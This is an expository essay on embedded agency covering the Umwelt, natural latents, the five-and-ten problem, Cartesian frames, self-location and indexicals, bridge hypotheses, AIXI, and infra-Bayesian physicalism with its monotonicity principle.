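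The biologist Jakob von Uexküll had a similar idea in the early twentieth century. He called the part of the world that an animal can perceive and affect its *Umwelt*, and argued that a bee and a human in the same meadow live in different ones. Ay and Löhr (2015) formalize this idea in *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent*, starting from the distinctions an agent can make. A distinction is a set of world states for which the agent can tell whether the actual state belongs to the set. If an agent can make two distinctions, it can in principle also make their combinations and opposites. Mathematicians call a collection of sets with these properties a σ-algebra.

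Ay and Löhr then define the Umwelt without reference to how the world works. Two world states are the same for the agent if every possible sequence of actions would lead to the same sensor readings with the same probabilities. Suppose an agent lives in a corridor of five rooms, and its only sensor detects whether it is in the leftmost room. It can distinguish that room from the other four by sensing alone. If it can also move left, it can distinguish all five rooms by counting its steps until the sensor responds. The colour of the walls never affects the sensor, so the colour is not part of the agent's Umwelt.

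On this definition, an agent that can sense but not act may still have a rich Umwelt, while one that acts without sensing has none. An outside observer who knows the world's mechanism may be able to attribute distinctions to the agent that the agent cannot identify from inside. But Ay and Löhr prove that, under certain mathematical conditions, another mechanism using only the distinctions the agent can identify would produce exactly the same sensor readings. An agent could therefore have laws that always work for it and still be wrong about how the world produces its experiences. This supports shminux's view that laws depend on the agent, although the formalism takes the agent's sensors and actions as given.

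The laws of different agents may not always be compatible. In classical physics, two correct but incomplete descriptions of the world can always be combined into a more detailed one. Hartle explains that this can fail in quantum theory, where two sets of coarse-grained histories may each have consistent probabilities even though no more detailed set includes both. He leaves open whether histories incompatible with ours could contain agents. If they could, those agents' laws might be correct but impossible to combine with ours in one description.

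The laws of physics also go well beyond what the argument can explain. Hartle claims only that a universe with agents must be comprehensible at the level where they function. A frog needs to predict where flies will go, but no animal needs to predict the mass of the Higgs boson to survive. The success of quantum field theory is therefore evidence that the world is far more compressible than it must be to contain agents.

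### Do different minds find the same abstractions?

If agents were free to divide up the world in any way that suited them, their laws might have little in common. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, identify conditions under which this cannot happen. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>, but may explain the connection between these parts with different hidden variables. Alice's variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

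- Mediation: for anyone who knows Λ, X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> are independent.
- Redundancy: X<sub>1</sub> alone is enough to determine Λ, and so is X<sub>2</sub>.

For example, the temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately a natural latent for two well-separated regions of it. One can measure the temperature in either region, and someone who knows it can learn almost nothing more about one region from the details of the other.

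Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's variable Λ is a natural latent, then any variable Bob uses to explain the whole connection between X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> also determines Λ. Intuitively, Bob's variable must contain all the information the two parts share, and Λ is part of that information. They also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use X<sub>1</sub> or X<sub>2</sub> as his variable, so Alice can be sure his variable determines hers only if each part determines it.

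In the world of copied cells, the theorem gives a tighter bound on the hidden bit when applied to many cells at once. A single cell leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the hidden bit. If X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> are single cells, the theorem guarantees only that Bob's variable leaves at most twice this, or 0.94 bits, which is nearly the whole bit. If they are instead the two halves of the world, with 500 cells each, the majority in either half gives the hidden bit with a chance of error below 10<sup>−110</sup>. Anyone who fully explains why the two halves agree must then have a concept that determines the hidden bit almost exactly.

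Wentworth and Lorell also cite evidence that minds converge in practice. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have picked out most of the things that words could refer to. Different neural networks also seem to develop similar internal representations. But humans have similar bodies, and the networks often learn from similar data, so this is weak evidence about minds with very different senses.

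The theorem applies only to agents that make the same predictions about the same two parts of the world. A bacterium and a physicist share few predictions, so the theorem barely constrains how similar their laws must be. Even two agents in the same simple world may share no predictions. Suppose 1,000 cells copy one hidden bit and another 1,000 copy a second, unrelated bit. An agent that depends only on the first group needs to track the first bit, and one that depends only on the second group needs to track the second. Both bits are natural latents, but the two agents have no concept in common. A third agent that depended on both groups would need both bits, so it could express the other two agents' laws in its own terms, but neither of them could express all of its laws.

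## How a part of the world can act on the rest

A model of the world helps an agent only if it affects what the agent does, and choosing what to do seems to require alternatives. Theories of rational choice represent the alternatives with a function that gives the value of each action's outcome, and the rational agent picks the action with the highest value. An embedded agent has no such function, because it takes only one of the possible actions, and a description of what happens does not include what the others would have led to.

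Conditional probability might seem to fill the gap. The probability of an outcome B given an action A is

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A).

But if an agent knows itself well enough to be certain that it won't do A, both terms on the right are zero, and 0/0 is undefined. Demski and Garrabrant show that an agent that reasons by logical proof rather than probability can fail in a stranger way.

### The five-and-ten problem

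An agent can take either five dollars or ten, and its goal is to get as much money as possible. Two short programs represent the agent and the world, and each can refer to the other's code. The world's program pays out whatever amount the agent takes. The agent's program searches for proofs of statements of the form "if the agent takes five, the world pays x, and if the agent takes ten, the world pays y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. It takes five if it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, and otherwise takes ten.

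If the search is long enough, it succeeds and the agent always takes five, even though ten dollars is more. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955: if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Here P is the statement "if the agent takes five, the world pays 5, and if the agent takes ten, the world pays 0".

1. Suppose that P is provable.
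2. A long enough search then finds the proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes five.
3. The world pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not take ten. In standard logic, an "if" statement with a false condition is true whatever follows the condition, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. Steps 1 to 4 prove that if P is provable, P is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes five.

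Every step is valid, and P is true. The agent takes five dollars because it has proved that taking ten would leave it with nothing, but that claim is true only because the agent takes five. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious. Searching longer does not help, because it makes the agent more likely to find the proof.

The agent's program is biased, since it takes five when it finds a suitable proof and ten by default. A fairer program would look for any proof of what both actions lead to, shortest first, and take the better action. It would take ten here, because the straightforward proof is very short. But suppose someone replaces the world's program with one that provably does the same thing but is harder to predict. The straightforward proof becomes longer, while the spurious one hardly grows, so the agent finds the spurious one first.

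An agent that is uncertain about its own actions avoids the division by zero, but its estimates can still be misleading. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It therefore associates going right with insanity and the resulting harm, so it keeps going left. Its estimate of what happens when it goes right is correct for a damaged agent but doesn't apply to a healthy one.

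An agent could collect better evidence by sometimes acting at random. It would then learn what happens when it does something unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it does the same thing as a rule. Suppose an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. The agent might get away with a single random theft, but the interviewer would reject it if its code showed a general tendency to steal.

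People have no trouble taking the ten dollars. Demski and Garrabrant point out that we view the problem from outside, as a world with a gap that different agents could fill, and that making this gap is most of what solving the problem takes. Laplace's demon also looks from outside, but in a complete description of the actual world, an agent already fills the gap.

### Options as a table

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) takes as its basic object a world with a gap for the agent's choice. A Cartesian frame on a set W of possible worlds consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a function from A × E to W that gives the world resulting from each pair of options. If the sets are finite, the frame is a table with a row for each of the agent's options and a column for each of the environment's.

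In Garrabrant's main example, the environment determines whether it rains, and the agent decides whether to carry an umbrella. There are four possible worlds: ur (umbrella, rain), us (umbrella, sun), nr (no umbrella, rain) and ns (no umbrella, sun).

| Agent's option | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | ur | us |
| No umbrella | nr | ns |
| Umbrella only in rain | ur | ns |
| Umbrella only in sun | nr | us |

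An agent that doesn't know the weather has only the first two options. An agent that checks the weather first has all four. The theory defines what each can do in terms of properties, such as "it is raining", which a world either has or lacks:

- The agent can ensure a property if every world in some row has it.
- The agent can prevent a property if no world in some row has it.
- The agent controls a property if it can both ensure and prevent it.
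- The agent can observe a property if, for any two options a and b, it also has the option "a if the property holds, otherwise b".

If the agent has only the options in the first two rows, it controls whether it has an umbrella. It can ensure the weaker property "umbrella or rain" by taking the umbrella, but it cannot prevent it, because it may rain anyway. It can neither ensure nor prevent rain. It also cannot observe rain, because it lacks the option "umbrella if it rains, otherwise none".

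With all four rows, the agent can observe rain. It also controls whether its umbrella matches the weather. Each of the six ways to pick two of the four worlds corresponds to a property. The agent controls four of these properties and can observe the other two, "rain" and "sun".

No agent can observe a property it controls. Suppose in some column, option a leads to a world with the property and option b to a world without it. To observe the property, the agent would need the option "b if the property holds, otherwise a". In that column, this option would produce the property exactly when it did not, so it cannot exist. So the environment alone must determine every observable property. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant's 2020 essay on the theory, treats this as a hint of time, because what an agent observes would have to come before what it controls.

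Adding a third column shows how sensitive these results are to the set of possible worlds. Suppose a meteor might strike before the agent is born. Every option leads to the same world in that column, so no property can hold throughout one row and fail throughout another, and the agent controls nothing. It can still ensure that it has an umbrella if there is no meteor. It can also observe the meteor strike, although it never exists in the world where the strike happens, because observing something in this theory only means having options that depend on it. The agent's choices make no difference if the meteor strikes, so "if there is a meteor, do a, otherwise b" has the same result as b.

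### Which frame to choose

The same four worlds fit into many other frames. The table below leaves out trivial properties, which are those that all or none of the worlds have.

| Agent of the frame | Its options | Environment's options | It controls | It can observe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person who doesn't know the weather | Umbrella or none | Rain or sun | Having an umbrella | Nothing |
| Person who knows the weather | All four rows of the first table | Rain or sun | Having an umbrella; whether it matches the weather | Rain |
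| The weather | Rain or sun | Umbrella or none | Rain | Nothing |
| Powerless bystander | Only one | Any of the four worlds | Nothing | Everything |
| Person and weather together | Any of the four worlds | Only one | Everything | Nothing |

Swapping rows and columns turns the first frame into the third. The theory treats the two sides alike, although nobody would conclude that the weather is an agent. One could also take "match the weather" and "don't match the weather" as the basic options and build "umbrella" and "no umbrella" from them as policies. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* deliberately favours neither set of basic options.

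Agents of different frames can also overlap. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) gives the example of a company. The company is a single agent at one level of description, but at other levels the agents are its sales department, or a personal assistant who belongs to both the department and the company.

What the same agent controls can depend on how much detail we record. Suppose we record only whether the person gets wet, which happens when it rains and there is no umbrella. Someone who doesn't know the weather can ensure staying dry by carrying an umbrella, but can't ensure getting wet, because the sun may be out. In this coarser description, the person therefore controls nothing.

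Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that facts about agency always depend on choices made by whoever applies the definition. They use a common definition: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to reach that goal. They argue that applying each of these conditions requires a prior choice.

- Boundary: when someone uses a stick to feel their way, the stick may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings.
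- Source of action: a causal model may contain an agent under one choice of variables and none under another.
- Goal: even a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees can count as having the goal of setting it to 20 degrees.
- Adaptation: a fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, and is not if only a change in the rule counts.

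Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. Their examples show that somebody has to choose, but some choices could still be better than others. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, yet physicists can convert speeds from one frame to another, and some quantities are the same in all frames. Garrabrant hopes to separate the features of agency that survive a change of description from those that do not. Abel and colleagues mention usefulness for prediction or explanation as a possible way to select a frame, but leave the question open. Usefulness would not help the demon choose, because it can predict everything without a frame.

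Physical laws narrow the choice without settling it. In the Game of Life, we can treat any three-by-three square of cells as the agent and the rest of the starting grid as the environment. The square can be filled in 512 ways, and each of them, combined with a way to fill the rest of the grid, leads to exactly one history. The game's rule therefore supplies the function that a frame requires. But it does so whether the square is empty or holds a glider, and a glider does not choose among 512 arrangements of its own cells. The rule determines what would follow from each arrangement, but not which arrangements, if any, are options for something in the square.

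### Options in the agent's model

One response is that the world contains no options. shminux defended this view in *Decisions are not about changing the world* (2018), arguing that, as far as we know from physics, people are automatons, perhaps partly random ones. On this view, making a decision means finding out which of several possible worlds one lives in. Similarly, a passenger who always predicted a car's turns correctly might feel like the driver.

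The essay recommends listing the possible worlds and comparing their payoffs. In one of its examples, an agent can take 1 dollar or 100 dollars. With a small probability p, a cosmic ray makes her take the amount she did not intend to take, and she must then pay 1,000 dollars for a medical check-up. Her average payoffs are

- trying to take 100: 100(1 − p) + (1 − 1,000)p = 100 − 1,099p;
- trying to take 1: 1(1 − p) + (100 − 1,000)p = 1 − 901p.

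Trying to take 100 is better whenever p is below one half. This avoids the mistake of the agent on the left path, because the list includes a world in which a healthy agent tries each action.

The method works only if the right worlds are on the list. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that has proved it will take five must remove the world in which it takes ten. One commenter on the essay objected that nobody has a general procedure for deriving the list from a description of the actual world. shminux replied that a world is possible for someone who has not yet ruled it out, so a person who hasn't looked up the thousandth digit of π can still count both worlds where it is even and worlds where it is odd as possible. On this view, an agent has options because it does not yet know which one it will take. Demski and Garrabrant consider the similar claim that agents invent their own counterfactuals.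 They think it leaves the main question unanswered, because agents do something in the real world when they decide, and a theory should describe what that is.

Another suggestion from the same discussion comes closer to such a description. It assigns each detailed state of the world to one coarse state, which covers many detailed ones. The coarse law may then allow several next states where the detailed law allows only one. For example, "the agent is at a fork in the road" covers some brain states that lead only to the left turn and others that lead only to the right, so the coarse description allows both turns. shminux accepted coarse laws of this sort, but denied that a single detailed state could lead to more than one coarse outcome.

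This fits the argument from compression well, because an agent's compressed model omits most of what goes on inside the agent and so usually doesn't determine what the agent will do next. The model doesn't determine the next toss of a coin either, but the toss isn't one of the agent's options, because the agent's deliberation doesn't settle it. A model that treats actions as options therefore has to represent the link between deliberation and action. The spurious proof shows what can go wrong when a self-model contains the agent's whole program.

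An agent that knows its source code could also avoid the contradiction by supposing that it has different code when it supposes that it acts differently. However, a world in which the agent has different code may also differ in other ways. If such worlds are unusually rich, the agent may choose the worse action because that action resembles what agents do in those worlds.

Another commenter rejected shminux's view of control as an illusion, arguing that agency consists of control systems, which experimental tests can detect in organisms and some machines but not in other things. A thermostat passes such a test if it turns on the heating to restore the temperature after someone opens a window. On this view, control is a fact about the world and does not require free choice. But the test compares what happens with and without the disturbance, so it again requires more than one case.

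### Goals as predictions about oneself

A frame contains no preferences among its worlds, so an agent with options and control still needs something more to have aims. In a recent proposal, the aims come from the agent's model of itself. The proposal divides the world into the agent, the external world and the processes that connect them, and assumes that the agent's model covers all three. The agent's goals are the events that are likely under this model only if the agent acts to bring them about.

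Suppose a commuter thinks there is a 95% chance that she will be at her desk at nine, and no chance if she stays in bed. Under the proposal, being at her desk is one of her goals because she expects it and it depends on what she does, whereas sunrise happens regardless of what she does and so isn't a goal. The proposal needs no separate list of desires, which suits an approach that starts from so few assumptions. It also excludes the bacterium, which has no self-model.

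However, the definition counts some outcomes as goals when they aren't. The commuter also expects to wear out her shoes if she walks to the station, but that isn't her goal. The definition also misses some goals, since someone who applies for a job with a 1% chance of success wants the job without expecting to get it.

The five-and-ten problem can also make a mistake count as a success. Once the agent has found the spurious proof, it expects to receive five dollars because it takes them, so receiving five dollars counts as its goal. If the agent is certain of its action, evaluating "only if the agent acts" again gives the undefined probability 0/0.

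The commenter's test for control systems suggests fixing this by counting an event as a goal only if the agent would change its behaviour to keep the event likely. If the trains stopped, the commuter would take a bus to work, but she would not go for a walk to wear out her shoes. This excludes the side effects but does not solve the problem of the unlikely job. It also depends on what the agent would do in circumstances that may never arise.

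### Correlation without control

shminux's minimal assumptions do not supply such circumstances. Suppose the demon's description covers 1,000 days, on which a person carried an umbrella whenever it rained and never when it was sunny. The person who knows the weather, has four options and always picks "umbrella only in rain" fits this record. So does a person with that single option, who carries an umbrella by reflex. The first controls whether there is an umbrella, while the second controls nothing, yet their umbrellas are equally well correlated with the rain. The minimal assumptions, together with the premise that agents use what they know to survive, provide a part of the world that is correlated with the rest. They do not determine whether that part has options, control or aims.

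The demon cannot make up for this by building a frame from the actual world alone. Garrabrant and colleagues treat two of the agent's options as the same if they lead to the same world whatever the environment does, and they apply the same rule to the environment's options. If W contains only the actual world, every frame with any options therefore reduces to a table with one row and one column. To get more rows, the demon needs other possible worlds and a reason to assign some of the differences between them to the agent.

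If options exist only in an agent's model, the demon has to find the agent before it can find the options. It could look for a part of the world that is correlated with its surroundings, then read that part's model to see which actions it leaves open. This might work for a person, but any options a bacterium has must come from an outside observer's description.

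## How an agent locates itself in its own model of the world

An agent that uses a description of the world from outside must work out which part of that world it is. Laplace's demon doesn't have this problem because it is outside the world it describes. Similarly, a visitor with a perfect map of a city must find where they are on it before they can use it to walk to the station. Philosophers have studied this problem through cases of people who know a great deal about the world but not who they are in it. More recently, researchers have tried to design agents mathematically that can solve it.

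### Knowing everything except who one is

The philosopher John Perry opened "The Problem of the Essential Indexical" (1979) with a story about following a trail of sugar along a supermarket floor, trying to tell the shopper with the torn sack that he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker each time Perry went round the counter, but he could not catch up. Finally he realised that he was the shopper he was chasing, and he stopped and rearranged the sack in his trolley.

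An indexical is a word such as "I", "here" or "now", whose reference depends on who uses it, where and when. Perry argued that no description can replace an indexical in explaining what people do. In his example, he believed that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he did not stop because he did not realize that he was that shopper. Believing that John Perry was making a mess would have made him stop only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which contains the indexical "I".

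Perry's shopper lacked an ordinary piece of information because he had not looked in his trolley. But in "Attitudes De Dicto and De Se" (1979), David Lewis imagined two gods who know every fact about their world. One sits on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other sits on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which god he is. Lewis suggested this might happen if both had an equally perfect view of every part of the world, so that neither could identify the place he was looking from.

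The gods cannot work out the answer from what they know:

1. Both have the same complete description of the world, and it contains no indexicals.
2. Whatever follows from this description is true for both of them.
3. "I am on the tallest mountain" is true for one and false for the other.
4. So it does not follow from the description.

Lewis therefore treated a possibility as a pair (w, i), where w is a world and i is an individual in it. The demon's knowledge reduces the worlds to one, but each god still has two pairs left. If they are equally likely, learning which is his own gives him one bit of information. With a million equally likely pairs, it would give him about twenty bits.

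The demon lacks self-location because it has no location in the world to know, not because it is missing a fact about the world. It knows for each god whether "I am on the tallest mountain" would be true if he said it, and it can predict when Perry will stop. Frank Jackson (2026) takes a related position on conscious experience, agreeing with Lok-Chi Chan and Kuei-Chen Chen that the indexicality of experience does not show that naturalism is incomplete.

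Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue in *The Inessential Indexical* (2013) that Perry's example shows nothing special about the word "I". Similarly, someone who wants to meet Superman may ignore Clark Kent because she does not know they are the same person. This is a good reply to the supermarket story, but it works less well for the gods, because each still has something to learn despite knowing every identity of that kind.

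An agent has to locate itself when it uses a description of the world that isn't written from its own point of view, such as a theory of physics. Many agents never face this problem. A bacterium, for example, has no map on which to find itself.

### Bridge hypotheses

Physics describes fields and particles, but an agent receives sensations or camera readings. A bridge hypothesis connects the two. For example, it might state that the agent sees green whenever a certain pattern of charge occurs in a certain chip. Demski and Garrabrant call the wider problem naturalized induction, which means learning models of the world that include the learner. In *Embedded World-Models*, part of their survey, they describe an agent that keeps separate its knowledge of itself, its hypotheses about the universe and a bridge hypothesis. They are unsure that this structure is right, partly because babies do not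 seem to learn this way.

AIXI's method of prediction, Solomonoff induction, uses programs weighted by length, with no separate bridge hypotheses. One such program might simulate the whole universe, find the agent's camera in the simulation and print what the camera records. The last two steps serve as a bridge hypothesis, but the predictor treats them like any other code. Nothing marks the simulated camera as the predictor's own, or the computer behind the camera as the machine doing the predicting. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* notes that, as a result, a Solomonoff predictor cannot by itself take into account that its data are being fed into a Solomonoff predictor.

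Rob Bensinger argues in *The Problem with AIXI* (2014) that Solomonoff induction is a poor foundation for artificial intelligence because of this dualism, not because it is uncomputable. One symptom he lists is "immortalism", in which an agent that does not identify itself with any physical object has no reason to expect that dropping an anvil on its computer would end its thinking.

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, describe another symptom. Suppose someone throws a towel over the camera and all its pixels go black. A Solomonoff predictor assigns some probability to the hypothesis that physics works as usual except that a constant of nature changes when all the pixels are black. Let the laws of physics take p bits to state, and the bridge to the camera b bits. The normal hypothesis then takes p + b bits. Since it already refers to the pixels, adding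 the exception might take only ten more, which makes the strange hypothesis about a thousandth as likely as the normal one. A physicist would consider it far less likely, because in purely physical terms the laws take p bits and the exception adds about b + 10, since it must first pick out this one camera from everything in the universe.

Kosoy and Appel argue that a long bridge can matter even though the number of serious errors a Solomonoff predictor makes grows only in proportion to the length of the correct hypothesis. Their reason is that practical learners can need far more time than this. Guessing a password of n binary digits, for example, can take 2<sup>n</sup> attempts. They add that an agent of this kind takes its own existence for granted, so it cannot treat the fact that the theory of evolution explains its existence as evidence for the theory.

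In the comments on *Solomonoff Cartesianism*, an earlier essay in Bensinger's series, one participant argued that agents need no special bridge hypotheses, because mathematical facts can have physical consequences. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, lets us predict that no computer searching for a counterexample will find one. The output of an agent's decision procedure is also a mathematical fact, so the agent could ask what would follow, in every universe it cares about, if its procedure gave a certain output for a certain input. Another participant replied that this doesn't explain how to recognise the procedure inside a universe, or what to do when a new sensor changes the agent's inputs.

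### Looking for one's own program

Kosoy and Appel offer an answer to the first of these questions. In their theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, a hypothesis is a joint belief about two things:

- the state of the physical universe, x, which can be an entire history, so the set of possible states does not need an order in time;
- the outputs of all programs, y, about which an agent can be uncertain because it cannot run every program.

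For example, a hypothesis might be that the number on a calculator's screen equals the output of a particular program. "Infra-Bayesian" means beliefs are sets of probability distributions instead of single distributions. The agent does not assign probabilities to the distributions in the set, and chooses the action with the best worst case.

The theory then needs a criterion for which programs the universe runs. Kosoy explains in Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) that the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different if the program's output were different. The bridge transform formalizes this by adding to each pair (y, x) a set α, which contains y and possibly other ways the programs could have turned out. In the simplest case, α is allowed if replacing y with any other member of α gives a pair that the hypothesis also permits.

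Take a single program that outputs 0 or 1, and a lamp.

1. Suppose the lamp is on exactly when the output is 1. The output is 0 and the lamp is off. The set {0, 1} is not allowed, because replacing 0 by 1 would give an output of 1 with the lamp off. Only {0} is allowed. The lamp settles the output, so the universe runs the program.
2. Suppose the lamp is off whatever the output. Now {0, 1} is allowed, so the universe may not be running the program. But {0} is allowed as well, because it contains nothing to replace 0 with. The universe may therefore be running the program after all.

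In intermediate cases, the result is a probability. If the lamp is on 90% of the time when the output is 1 and 20% of the time when the output is 0, the two distributions of the lamp's state overlap by 30%, so the probability that the universe runs the program is at least 70%.

To find itself, the agent applies this test to its own source code, which takes the agent's history of actions and observations as input and returns its next action. To check whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent compares the case where its program responds to a red room by raising the left hand with the case where it raises the right. If the physical world differs between these cases, the universe runs the program with "red room" as input, and the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room, even though the hypothesis contains no reference to the agent's eyes or camera.

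This also changes Lewis's question. If both gods run the same program on the same input, the theory does not distinguish them, and each decision determines what both do. If their programs or inputs differ, a god who knows his own program and input can look them up in the description. Kosoy accepts that the number of copies of an agent has no meaning in this theory, and told Filan that it is hard to define a theory in which it does. Two servers in different rooms might count as two copies, but it is unclear whether a computer that calculates every byte twice to catch errors should count as one or two. The theory does not derive self-location from the description, however. The agent has to start out knowing that a certain program is its own, and this knowledge is as indexical as "I am John Perry".

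A universe might run the agent's program on a false history, as in a Boltzmann brain. An agent that took such cases seriously could never trust its memory enough to learn. Kosoy and Appel therefore add a rule that the agent can count an action as its own only if the universe also runs its program on every earlier part of the same history. They call the resulting definition tentative.

### Which programs does the demon find?

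The bridge transform works only for an observer who is uncertain about what programs output. If a hypothesis allows only one combination of program outputs, α can contain only that combination, and the universe counts as running every program. Kosoy gives the example of 2 + 2. Anyone who already knows the answer must say that the universe is always running this calculation.

Laplace's demon has no such uncertainty, so it would find every agent running everywhere. The transform does not solve the problem of Putnam's rock for the demon, and that problem casts doubt on any claim about which computations run. Kosoy and Appel recognize a related worry, that which programs run may depend on what the agent knows. They reply that an agent's knowledge is part of the physical universe, so another agent who knew about it might have to agree about which programs run. They leave open whether a theorem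 could establish this.

### The monotonicity principle

An agent in this theory can care only about which programs the universe runs and what they output. The monotonicity principle further restricts its preferences, because running more programs can never make things worse. Suppose an agent cares only about seeing a red room and seeing a green room, and let L be its loss, a measure of how bad an outcome is. The principle requires

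L(neither) ≥ L(red only) ≥ L(both) and L(neither) ≥ L(green only) ≥ L(both).

For a selfish agent, death is then the worst possible outcome. For any agent, no world can be worse than the destruction of everything.

The principle follows from the second lamp example. An agent can be sure that a program is running but never that it is not, because a more detailed description of the universe might reveal a place where it runs. Suppose an agent wants to prevent a program that amounts to a person suffering. Whatever the agent does, the program might still be running somewhere. Since the agent judges each action by its worst case, the loss from this program is the same for every action and doesn't affect its choice.

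Most people can imagine lives and worlds that are worse than nothing, so the principle does not fit human values. Kosoy and Appel call this odd and suggest several responses. Humans may not be perfect physicalists, or the theory may be wrong. Perhaps nobody can be certain that death is the end, so an agent could prefer the chance of an afterlife to the worst possible life. The last option is to accept the principle. Assuming that only the programs known to run are running would remove the problem, but a more detailed description could then contradict a less detailed one.

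*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* argues that, with some extra assumptions, the principle follows even without physicalism from treating the world as though a malevolent deity controlled everything the agent is uncertain about, and that this is a significant flaw in the whole approach. Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) changes the definitions so that the principle no longer applies. One change lets a hypothesis state directly which programs run, provided that logically equivalent programs always run together. Agents can then have more human preferences, but the hypotheses must contain information that the original theory derived.

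### Predicting one's own actions

Another way to put the agent into its model is to have it predict its own actions along with its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter examined what goes wrong when their variant, joint AIXI, does this. Joint AIXI is harder to compute than any of its own hypotheses, so its actual behaviour may not be among the possibilities it considers. Wyeth and Hutter therefore assumed the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

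In a very simple test environment, each percept repeats the action before it. A person would notice this within a few steps, but for some sequence of actions, joint AIXI never becomes permanently confident that the next percept will match the action. The probability it assigns to all the percepts so far falls towards zero, while the probability ordinary AIXI assigns to them stays above a fixed positive number.

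The cause is that Solomonoff induction's probabilities for the next symbol add up to less than one, because some programs stop printing. Wyeth and Hutter show that if we rescale them to add up to one, joint AIXI learns every deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions. The original version keeps assigning some probability to there being no next percept at all, rather than coming to expect the wrong one. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose the troublesome actions itself, or whether rescaling also works for environments that involve chance.

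Joint prediction also makes the agent's actions evidence about the world. Suppose an agent considers two universes equally likely. In one it rains and the agent takes an umbrella 90% of the time, and in the other the sun shines and it takes one 10% of the time. If the agent now decides to take an umbrella, its probability of rain rises from 50% to 90%, although it has not looked outside. This update is reasonable if something about the weather influenced the decision, but a mistake otherwise.

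Meulemans and colleagues regard this effect as an advantage when agents resemble one another. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two copies of an agent each choose whether to cooperate. Suppose both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. If q is the probability that the other makes the same choice, the average payoffs are

- for cooperating: 3q;
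- for defecting: 5(1 − q) + q = 5 − 4q.

Cooperating is better if q, the probability that both agents make the same choice, is above 5/7, or about 71%. For exact copies q is close to 1, so an agent that treats its own choice as evidence of the other's cooperates. In standard game theory, defecting is the rational choice because neither agent's choice causes the other's.

In the theory of Meulemans and colleagues, the agent has a prior that favours short descriptions of the universe. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, since much of the description can serve for both. The agent therefore expects others to be somewhat similar to itself from the start, without being told.

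The theory also avoids joint AIXI's difficulty by ensuring that the agent assigns some probability to the actual universe, including itself. Game theorists call this a grain of truth. The agent's predictions then converge to the correct probabilities, even if the future does not resemble the past. In games with several such agents, each one's behaviour eventually comes close to the best response to its beliefs, including those about how its choices are connected with the others'.

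A grain of truth is hard to provide because two agents that predict each other by simulation never finish. The first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on. Meulemans and colleagues use a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about machines that can consult the device. When every definite answer would be wrong, it answers at random. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of versions of AIXI that use such oracles, partly because a program can approximate one with guesses that eventually settle. Those versions still require unlimited computing power.

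### How complete a self-model can be

An agent cannot have unlimited computing power if it is a small part of its world. It can nevertheless contain a complete description of its own program. The method, called quining, also works in English:

Print two copies of the following, the second one in quotation marks: "Print two copies of the following, the second one in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the instruction itself. The quoted text serves both as a command and as material to copy, so the description does not need to contain another description of itself. Programs can use the same method to obtain their own source code and then compute with it, as infra-Bayesian physicalism requires.

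However, a program's full state includes everything in its memory, not only its source code. Suppose an agent has n bits of memory and uses m of them for a model of itself. The model can represent at most 2<sup>m</sup> states, but the agent has 2<sup>n</sup>. If m is smaller than n, some different states must have the same representation in the model. If m equals n, the agent has no memory left for anything else, including a model of its surroundings. *Embedded World-Models* makes the same point in saying that an agent can't fit inside its own head.

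An agent also cannot find out what it will do by simulating itself in advance. Suppose it takes T steps to reach a decision, including a step-by-step simulation of the whole process. Each simulated step takes at least one real step, so the simulation takes at least T steps. Starting it takes at least one more, so T would have to be at least T + 1, which is impossible. A faster machine outside the agent could finish the simulation before the agent decides, and so could the demon.

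The agent might instead look for a shortcut, such as a proof about its own code, but the five-and-ten problem shows that this can lead to a bad choice. If an agent always does the opposite of what its self-model predicts, no definite prediction of its action can be correct. Randomness can help, as with the traffic map. If the agent picks left or right by tossing a coin, a self-model that gives each a probability of one half is correct.

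An embedded agent's model of itself is therefore lossy, like its model of everything else, but a lossy model is often sufficient. A person who plans to catch a train at nine needs to know that she will probably be at the station, not which neurons will fire on the way.

### What the agent receives, and in what order

| Approach | What it assumes about time | What it assumes about input | How the agent finds itself |
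|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff prediction | Inputs arrive in order | One given stream of symbols | A bridge hidden inside each program |
| Infra-Bayesian physicalism | Timeless physical states, but ordered histories with a fixed maximum length | Fixed sets of actions and observations, and a computer that the agent can use | It looks for its own source code |
| Joint AIXI | Numbered steps | Actions and percepts in turn | It does not have to, since the sequence is its own |
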